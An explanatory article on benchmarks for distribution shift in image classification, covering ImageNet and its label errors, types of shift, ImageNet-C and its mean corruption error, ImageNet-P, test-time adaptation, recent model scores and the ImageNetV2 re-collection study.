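# Benchmarks for distribution shift in image classification, from ImageNet-C to WILDS

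## What distribution shift is and how an image classifier is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "barbershop" or "suspension bridge". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using labelled pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the training pictures come from and the distribution of pictures in testing or use. A classifier with a high test score often does worse under such a shift, and since 2018 researchers have built many test sets to measure how much worse.

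Some of those test sets consist of photographs that a program has edited, for example by adding noise or blur. Others consist of unedited pictures from a new source, such as a different hospital. Edited pictures are much easier to produce, because nobody has to collect new ones and the old labels usually still apply. So it matters a lot whether a model that improves on edited pictures also improves on unedited ones.

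### ImageNet

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images introduced in 2009. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges them by meaning. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. By "ImageNet", researchers usually mean ImageNet-1k, a smaller version from the 2012 edition of a yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes cover animals, plants, foods, tools and environments such as lakesides, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, and 120 of them are dog breeds.

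To find pictures of a class, the team sent its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Search engines return a limited number of results, so the team also added a word from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then compared the candidate images with a definition of the class and picked those that showed it. Several workers voted on each image. Classes that people agree on less quickly, such as Burmese cats, needed more votes than classes such as cats.

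The workers' instructions were to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects but to avoid drawings and paintings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the wording as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Because of this rule, a drawing of a lighthouse counts as a shift for a model trained on ImageNet.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr, while its validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. So even the standard ImageNet score involves a small shift. The organizers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images private, so most papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. In the literature on shift, "the ImageNet test set" nearly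 always means these validation images.

The labels are worse than people once thought. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, or 99.7% correct. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, after trained annotators relabeled the whole set with help from AI models. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. Part of the disagreement with the older figure may come from the task, because confirming a proposed label is easier than choosing among 1,000, especially for lookalike species. One "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder photographed by a wildlife biologist based in Utah. The annotators also found at least 410 images of drawings, toys and other likenesses,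 so the rule against drawings did not keep all of them out.

### Accuracy and the assumption behind it

For each picture, a trained network gives every class a score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The test pictures are "held out", meaning they were not used in training. Volkov and colleagues say that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The strongest model in their comparison, EVA-02, scores 91.3% with the original labels and 91.4% with the corrected ones, leaving out the images with no valid class.

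The usual way to set the weights is empirical risk minimization (ERM), or standard training. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, which is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the average penalty over the n training pictures as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ is its label. The average covers only pictures in the training set. If most cows in that set stand on grass, using green pixels to help predict "cow" lowers the average, so training tends to produce a network whose answers depend partly on grass. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

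Researchers want to know a model's error on all the pictures it could face, but they can't measure that directly. Recht and colleagues describe the standard workaround, in which researchers assume that there is a true distribution of labelled pictures, draw a test set from it, and use the error on the test set to estimate the error on the whole distribution. If the training, test and future pictures are all independent draws from that one distribution, the estimate differs from the true error only by chance. With 10,000 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. Nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution.

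After deployment, a classifier can encounter images unlike its training data for fairly ordinary reasons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a medical model that developers train on patients from a few hospitals and then offer to many others. Their benchmark, *WILDS*, is built from real deployments. Ecologists face the same problem when they train a model on one set of camera traps, which photograph passing animals, and then install new ones elsewhere. Collecting training data from every future hospital or camera is often infeasible. Images also change over time. A mobile phone from the late 2000s, when the ImageNet team was collecting pictures, doesn't look much like a later one.

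Researchers knew about the problem long before 2018. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), a volume devoted to it, defines dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and testing, which is what "distribution shift" means today.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) complained that some object recognition datasets meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". They compared popular datasets partly by how well a model trained on one did on another. They also proposed testing whether a classifier could name the dataset a picture came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* repeated this test with modern networks and three large, diverse collections. The network named the right collection for 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with about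 33% for guessing, so making datasets bigger and more varied evidently did not make them interchangeable.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought distributional shift into AI safety by listing it among five research problems related to accidents. They argued that most machine learning systems are only guaranteed to perform well if the training and test distributions are identical, which is "difficult to check and rare in practice". They were especially worried about confident errors. For example, a speech system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. They therefore wanted a model under shift to perform well often and to be able to recognize when it is performing badly.

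### Known classes and unknown classes

People often confuse out-of-distribution generalization with out-of-distribution detection, partly because both are abbreviated "OOD". If a classifier has "school bus" on its list of labels, generalization means still choosing that label, the correct one, for a school bus in heavy snow. Detection means recognizing that an image doesn't belong, such as an X-ray of a hand shown to the same classifier. No label on the list is correct for the X-ray, so the best outcome is a warning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes the same distinction.

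The test sets from ImageNet-C to WILDS mostly concern generalization, which is how well a model classifies changed images of known classes. Skill at generalization doesn't guarantee skill at detecting unfamiliar images, or vice versa. For example, a model could flag every snowy photograph as unfamiliar and still classify a bus in one of them as a snowplough.

### Four kinds of shift

In the definitions below, P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, x is a picture, and y is its label. The first three definitions follow Yang and colleagues, and the last follows Koh and colleagues.

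- Covariate shift: P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). The pictures change, but the rule that gives a picture its label stays the same.
- Label shift: P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Some classes become more common and others rarer, but the pictures within each class look as they did before.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). The relation between picture and label changes, so the same picture can get a different label.
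- Subpopulation shift: P = p₁D₁ + … + pₖDₖ and Q = q₁D₁ + … + qₖDₖ, where each D is the distribution of one group and the weights p and q differ. Every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, in a different proportion.

If the test groups are all absent from the training data, as with a new hospital, the problem is domain generalization instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how differently these can affect the same classifier. Suppose it separates cows from camels, and its training data contain mostly cows on grass and camels on sand. The original test set has the same mix. The table gives the number of correct answers in each group, from a total of 1,000 pictures.

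| Group | Original test set | Covariate shift | Label shift | Subpopulation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 380 of 400 | 300 of 400 | 684 of 720 | 95 of 100 |
| Cows on sand | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 108 of 180 | 240 of 400 |
| Camels on grass | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 8 of 20 | 160 of 400 |
| Camels on sand | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 72 of 80 | 90 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% | 87.2% | 58.5% |

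In the covariate shift example, a dry summer might turn the grass yellow, so that it looks more like sand, but a cow standing on it is still a cow. The classifier now gets fewer cows and more camels right on grass. These changes partly cancel, so overall accuracy falls by only four points.

In the label shift, cows go from half of the pictures to 90%. Accuracy rises even though the classifier is unchanged, because it was already more accurate on cows (88%) than on camels (80%).

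Under the subpopulation shift, cows and camels remain equally common, but most cows are on sand and most camels are on grass. Accuracy within each group does not change, yet overall accuracy drops to 58.5%. On a test set of only camels on grass, it would be 40%. Researchers who study subpopulation shift therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

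In concept shift, the correct labels change while the pictures stay the same. Suppose 100 of the original pictures show both animals. The first labellers named the animal nearest the camera, but new labellers name the larger one, which flips all 100 labels. If the classifier matched 90 of the old labels, it matches 10 of the new ones, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 76% even though its answers haven't changed. Better vision alone can't fix this, because the new rule can't be inferred from the pictures.

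The definitions overlap. A picture of a cow shows a cow no matter how common cows are, so the label shift and subpopulation shift in the table also leave P(y|x) unchanged and technically count as covariate shifts.

Knowing the kind of shift helps because some kinds can be corrected for. Amodei and colleagues explain that under covariate shift, one can weight each old example by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of how common it is in the new data to how common it was in the old. In the cow example, the subpopulation shift makes cows on sand and camels on grass four times as common and the other two groups a quarter as common. Applying those weights to the original column gives 95 + 240 + 160 + 90 = 585 correct answers, or 58.5%, without any new labels. But the method fails when the distributions are far apart. If no old picture contains yellow grass, for example, there are none to give more weight. The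 method also assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed, which cannot be tested without labels from the new data, and this makes it a poor basis for a safety argument.

### Synthetic and natural shift

The four definitions describe what changes in the distribution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separately classifies shifts by how the test images were produced. It calls a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Examples are added noise, blur, simulated fog, heavy JPEG compression and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to cause an error. ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted ImageNet photographs, is a synthetic shift. A shift is natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images, such as newly collected photographs or neighbouring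 frames from a video.

"Natural" is a slightly misleading word for this, because it means only that nobody edited the pictures. Taori and colleagues also apply it to ImageNet-A, even though its creators selected the photographs artificially, keeping only the ones that a particular network got wrong.

A synthetic shift has a precise definition, works on any picture, and lets researchers compare the same photograph with and without the change. In a natural shift, lighting, camera angle, object type and background may all change at once, in ways nobody can specify exactly. Natural test sets also need new labels, and a wrong label can look like a mistake by the model. Taori and colleagues therefore used only natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier should perform about equally well on the old and new test sets. Most earlier robustness research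 had used synthetic shifts, so it was unclear how much robustness to edited pictures carries over to shifts in real data.

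## Digitally corrupted images: ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known synthetic benchmark, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that imitate 15 common kinds of damage to a photograph, each at five levels of severity, and ran them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 damaged copies of each image, for a total of 3.75 million.

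| Family | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The programs add some random variation, so no two images get the same fog. The finished files are lightly compressed JPEGs, which means an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

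Any drop in accuracy between the original images and the corrupted copies comes from the corruption, and anyone can download the same files and repeat the test exactly. The original labels are least trustworthy at severity 5, which accounts for a fifth of the ImageNet-C images, because "dog" isn't really a fair label if nobody can see the dog. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves that level out because the corruption often hides the object.

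ImageNet-C is for testing only. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage such training and ask researchers who do it to say so. Researchers may train with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. To tune a method, they can use four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

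The rule exists because the benchmark should measure how a model handles damage it hasn't seen before, and training on one kind of damage may not help with another. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites findings that training with Gaussian noise makes a model better on Gaussian noise but worse on fog and contrast changes. A model trained on all 15 types could score very well and still fail on a sixteenth.

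### Average case and worst case

Most earlier research on robustness in deep learning for vision had concerned other problems, above all adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two ideas with a pair of formulas:

Corruption robustness: E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness: min_{‖δ‖ₚ < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y )

In both, f is the classifier and D is the distribution of labelled pictures. The first formula takes a random picture x, applies a random corruption c from the set C, and gives the probability that the classifier still outputs the correct label y. It is an average. In the second, δ is a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size, and b is a small limit on that size. The "min" picks whichever allowed change does the most damage to this particular classifier, so the result is a worst case. (Read literally, the formula applies one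 δ to every picture. In practice, attackers usually compute a new δ for each picture.)

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained some networks on common distortions and others on adversarial examples, and concluded that robustness to one is independent of robustness to the other.

The average in the first formula is supposed to weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies, and they surely differ between a camera on a snowy road and a document scanner, so ImageNet-C gives every type and severity the same number of images. Its score measures how well a model does on this particular mixture, not how often the model will fail in use.

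Laugros and colleagues also object to ImageNet-C's mix of distortions. It has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotation, no translation (shifting the picture sideways or up and down), and no objects partly hidden behind others. To see whether the noises and blurs overlap, they trained copies of a standard 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on one distortion each and tested them on the others. Under Gaussian noise, an ordinary copy kept 81% of its clean accuracy, while one trained on salt-and-pepper noise kept 98% or more. Under defocus blur, the ordinary copy kept 61% and one trained on frosted-glass blur kept 96%.

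If that holds generally, seven of the 15 corruption types, and so nearly half the score, measure roughly two abilities. But their networks only had to distinguish five broad groups of animals. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an older study in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle others, so the amount of overlap probably depends on the task.

### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the rise of deep learning in computer vision, gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% wrong under changed brightness, averaged over the five severities. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. For corruption type c, the corruption error is:

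CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

E(s,c) is the model's top-1 error rate at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. Researchers write it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers still use as a baseline, has these corruption errors in the paper's table:

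| Family | Corruption errors of ResNet-50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 245 |
| Blur | defocus 75, glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 322 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 276 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | 310 |

The total is 1,153, and 1,153 / 15 = 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding in the table.

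An mCE measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it should not be read as the percentage of images the model gets wrong. ResNet-50's CE of 80 for Gaussian noise means it makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet's error rate on these images is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's is about 71%. An mCE can also exceed 100, as it does for SqueezeNet, a small network that scores 104.4.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes each point of error count for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled fairly well. If a model's error falls by one percentage point, its CE falls by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise.

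### Progress from AlexNet to ResNet

An mCE of 76.7 looks like real progress on corruption. But ResNet-50 is also much better than AlexNet on clean images, and a model that recognizes more clean images will usually recognize more damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score that counts only the additional errors:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(s,c) − A(clean)]

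The relative mCE is the ratio of a model's increase in error to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruption types. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, and AlexNet's rises by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio is 1.04, so ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet, even though its CE of 80 makes it look more robust.

The same thing happens across the whole benchmark. The averages over corruption types below follow from the paper's tables.

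| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on corrupted images | 79% | 61% |
| Increase in error | 35 points | 37 points |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

Clean error fell by almost 20 points and corrupted error by 18. This lowered the mCE, but the gap between clean and corrupted images stayed about the same. The paper's main finding was that several years of better architectures had improved accuracy but barely changed robustness itself. The VGG networks, which came between the two, had higher relative mCEs than both, between 111 and 123.

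How bad this looks depends on how one measures the drop in accuracy. Laugros and colleagues divide corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy instead of subtracting. By that measure, ResNet-50 clearly improves on AlexNet, keeping 51% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C compared with AlexNet's 37%. Subtraction also makes weak models look more robust than they are. A network that guesses at random has a relative mCE of about zero because corruption doesn't lower its accuracy, so relative mCE is meaningful only alongside ordinary mCE.

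Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested some networks that did not show this stagnation. DenseNet-121, whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. Some plausible fixes reduced robustness. Running a denoising program on each image before giving it to ResNet-50 raised the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also smoothed away detail in images that had no noise.

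### ImageNet-P and flip probability

The same paper introduced ImageNet-P (P for perturbation), which tests whether a model's predictions stay stable when a picture changes very slightly. Each validation image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of change, such as sliding the picture by one pixel per frame, tilting it a little, or brightening it.

The score is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames on which the model's top answer differs. For m sequences of n frames each:

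FP = 1/(m(n−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

Here xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is frame j of sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, and the bracket is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. A sequence of 31 frames gives 30 comparisons, so if the answer changes three times, the flip probability is 10%. Noise sequences have no natural order, so each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. When the picture gradually changes size, ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% and AlexNet has one of 23.5%. ResNet-18's "flip rate" is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, or 66%.

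The formula for flip probability doesn't use the true label. A model that calls a toucan a pelican in all 31 frames gets a perfect score, so flip probability measures consistency and needs an accuracy figure beside it. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P sometimes rank models differently. VGG-19 is worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7) but more consistent on ImageNet-P, with a mean flip rate of 66.9% against 72.8%. Adversarial logit pairing, an adversarial defence that attackers had already defeated, cut flips by 41% on a small-image version of ImageNet-P. This result is slightly at odds with the claim that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

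### Smaller images and 3D scenes

Hendrycks and Dietterich also applied the corruptions to CIFAR-10, a popular collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. This version, CIFAR-10-C, takes much less compute to run and is still in use. For example, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trains simple classifiers on a network's internal features using clean CIFAR-10 images, then tests them on the corrupted ones. But Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in the 2018 version of the ImageNet-C paper that results on 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones, so a gain on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence of greater robustness on ordinary photographs.

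A more serious worry is whether the simulated damage resembles real damage. ImageNet-C's motion blur smears the whole picture evenly, whereas a real moving camera smears nearby objects more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which take the shape of the scene into account. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

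I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

In this formula, x is a pixel, R is its colour in the clean picture, A is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, d is the distance to the object, and β measures how dense the fog is. The value t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog. If β is 0.1 per metre, 61% of the light from a cow five metres away gets through, compared with 5% from a cow thirty metres away.

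ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with another neural network. On scenes where the true distances were known, a model's errors with estimated and true distances had a correlation of 0.79. They also refocused 200 images with their own method and with Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, and ImageNet-C's flat defocus blur matched After Effects less well. This is decent evidence for one type of corruption, but it compares one simulation with another, and the model tested estimated surface orientation instead of classifying objects.

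The extra realism hasn't changed classifiers' results much. Kar and colleagues found similar general trends on ImageNet-C and their 3D version of ImageNet, with some differences. For instance, a method of training on noise beat AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, on ImageNet-C but only matched it on the 3D corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both benchmarks for a range of networks. A standard ResNet-50 gets 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 73.2 on the 3D version, and ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, gets 53.6 and 53.1.

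Real bad weather is a harder test than digital corruption. Yang, Shi and colleagues propose a training method that favours the parts of a network that respond steadily to corruption, and they also tested it on six networks that outline objects in images. On digitally corrupted street scenes, the method raised the usual score, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, by an average of 4.0 points. On ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average gain was 0.9 points, and most of that came from one network. The comparison is imperfect because the digital set includes kinds of damage that ACDC lacks, and the task is not classification. Still, the results give reason to doubt that progress on simulated weather brings equal progress on real weather.

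Few researchers can settle this, because they tend to study synthetic corruptions and real camera faults separately. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the two as largely independent fields, and notes that the synthetic benchmarks group corruptions in ways that are convenient for design rather than by how images form.

### Models that adapt to a corruption

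ImageNet-C tests a model on each image as if the model had never seen that kind of corruption before. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue that this is often unrealistic. A hospital scanner produces the same artefacts day after day, dirt stays on a factory camera, and a car in a hailstorm records thousands of frames of hail. A model could use these unlabelled images to adapt to the corruption.

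Their method relies on batch normalization, a common component of neural networks. At many points inside the network, it takes the signals, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that the next layer always receives inputs on the same scale. During testing, the network normally uses means and variances recorded from clean training images. Noise or fog changes the signals, the recorded values stop fitting, and every later layer gets inputs on the wrong scale. The remedy is to estimate the values again from corrupted images. With only a few images, the new estimates are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the old ones:

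μ = N/(N+n) · μ_train + n/(N+n) · μ_test

They do the same for the variance. Here n is the number of corrupted images, and N sets how much weight the training values get. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training mean gets two thirds of the weight and the mean from the corrupted images gets one third.

| Images available to ResNet-50 for adaptation | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| 1 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 65.0 |
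| 50,000 | 62.2 |

The method changes none of the network's weights and uses no labels, so the features needed to recognize the objects must have survived the corruption, and much of the lost accuracy came from bad scaling. All 25 standard architectures in the study improved, often by about ten points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reported the same effect at about the same time. Later methods also update some of the weights. At the highest severity, Yang, Shi and colleagues measured 31.5% accuracy for re-estimated statistics alone and 42.2% for the best of eight methods.

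The gains depend on many images sharing the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adaptation also did little for most of the natural shifts they tried. It did not lower the error on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, and the error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a network got them wrong. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, the error fell by about two points. Adaptation helped more with drawings and other artistic renditions, where the error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%.

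The objection seems right for the scanner and the hailstorm. It is weaker for a phone app that receives single photographs from different users, each corrupted differently. Schneider and colleagues suggest reporting scores both with and without adaptation, which would cover both situations.

### Recent scores

Newer models have far lower mCEs, and most of the change comes with far larger training sets. The first three rows below are from Yang, Shi and colleagues. The rest are from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced Meta's model of the same name. For those rows, Meta's team left each large network unchanged and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. None of the scores uses test-time adaptation.

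| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | ImageNet, with stronger alterations of the training images | 80.7% | 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet, with a modern training recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | more than 40 billion image–text pairs | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | a curated collection of images, without captions | 87.3% | 24.1 |
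| PEcore | image–text pairs, 86 billion samples | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion curated Instagram images, plus ImageNet and other collections | 88.4% | 19.6 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average error of very roughly 15% on corrupted images, compared with 11.6% on clean ones. Its accuracy drops by about four points on corrupted images, while ResNet-50's drops by 37. Clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the scores in the lower half of the table, since SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but makes about 50% more errors on corrupted ones.

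Schneider and colleagues had seen an early version of this. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7 with adaptation. The same architecture, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, started at 51.7 and gained almost nothing from adaptation, perhaps because the larger training set had already provided the same benefit.

The rule against training on the corruptions is hard to interpret for models trained on billions of photographs from the internet. Nobody ran the ImageNet-C programs on those photographs, but many of them must be blurred, noisy, foggy or badly compressed. This suspicion motivated LAION-C, a later set of distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave a new Instagram filter as an example of a novel corruption that people handle easily.

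## Repeating the collection of a test set: ImageNetV2

ImageNet-C differs from ImageNet because a program damaged the photographs. Recht and colleagues instead tried to make new test sets that differed from the old ones as little as possible. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, often adjusting a model until its score went up. They commonly worried that some of the progress held only for those images. Testing the models on new images, collected from the same sources in the same way, would show whether it did.

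### Rebuilding the two test sets

CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small images that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its search word, then took new pictures from the 25 most common words in each class. The mix of words matters because it determines what the pictures show. The most common word in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a set made up mostly of passenger jets would have been a different test. One author took the role of the students who had originally picked the images, following the same instruction sheet, and another took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

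The ImageNetV2 team repeated the process used to collect ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr, ImageNet's main source, with the same WordNet synonyms, mostly for photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognize. The search produced 208,145 candidates. Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed the class, and at least ten workers judged each picture. Every set of 48 included a few original validation images, so the team could measure how often the same workers accepted them.

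The researchers then checked the chosen images by hand over 33 rounds, removing mistakes and near-duplicates and drawing replacements. In one round, about half of the images selected for the great white shark class showed museum models or statues. They did not measure any classifier's accuracy until the set was finished. The result, ImageNetV2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

### The drop in accuracy

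Every model did worse on the new images. The drops were 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet results, with each model's rank among the 67 models in parentheses:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best in 2018 | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21) | 67.0% (21) | 11.3 |
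| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43) | 61.9% (44) | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64) | 44.0% (64) | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep learning | 35.1% (65) | 24.1% (65) | 11.0 |

PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best model in the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on that measure, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

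acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

For ResNet-152, the formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, and the weakest model lost 15 points while the strongest lost only 3.

Later studies use a line like this as a baseline and call accuracy above it effective robustness. Recht and colleagues tested whether a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples would rise above the line. It landed almost exactly on the line, so its robustness to one kind of synthetic change did not help with new photographs.

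### Did the models overfit the old images?

Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts. Let L be a model's error rate, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the distributions that the two sets come from. Then:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

- The adaptivity gap, L(D) − L(S), is the amount by which the old test set understates the error because researchers tuned their models on those same images.
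- The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), is the extra error that arises because the new collection process produces harder pictures.
- The generalization gap, L(S′) − L(D′), is luck in drawing the new sample.

Luck can't explain much. With 10,000 images, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most about two points either way.

The scores of a single model aren't enough to separate the other two gaps, but comparing many models helps. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning caused the drop, they should lose the most. If a decade of work raised the old score from 70% to 80% but only half of the gain was real, the new score would rise by five points, and the slope of new scores against old ones would be 0.5. The actual slopes were above 1, and the newer models lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause.

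The argument does not exclude every form of overfitting. Tuning could have made all models lose about the same number of points, which would move the whole line down without changing its slope. To rule this out, researchers would need a second test set from the original collection that had been kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

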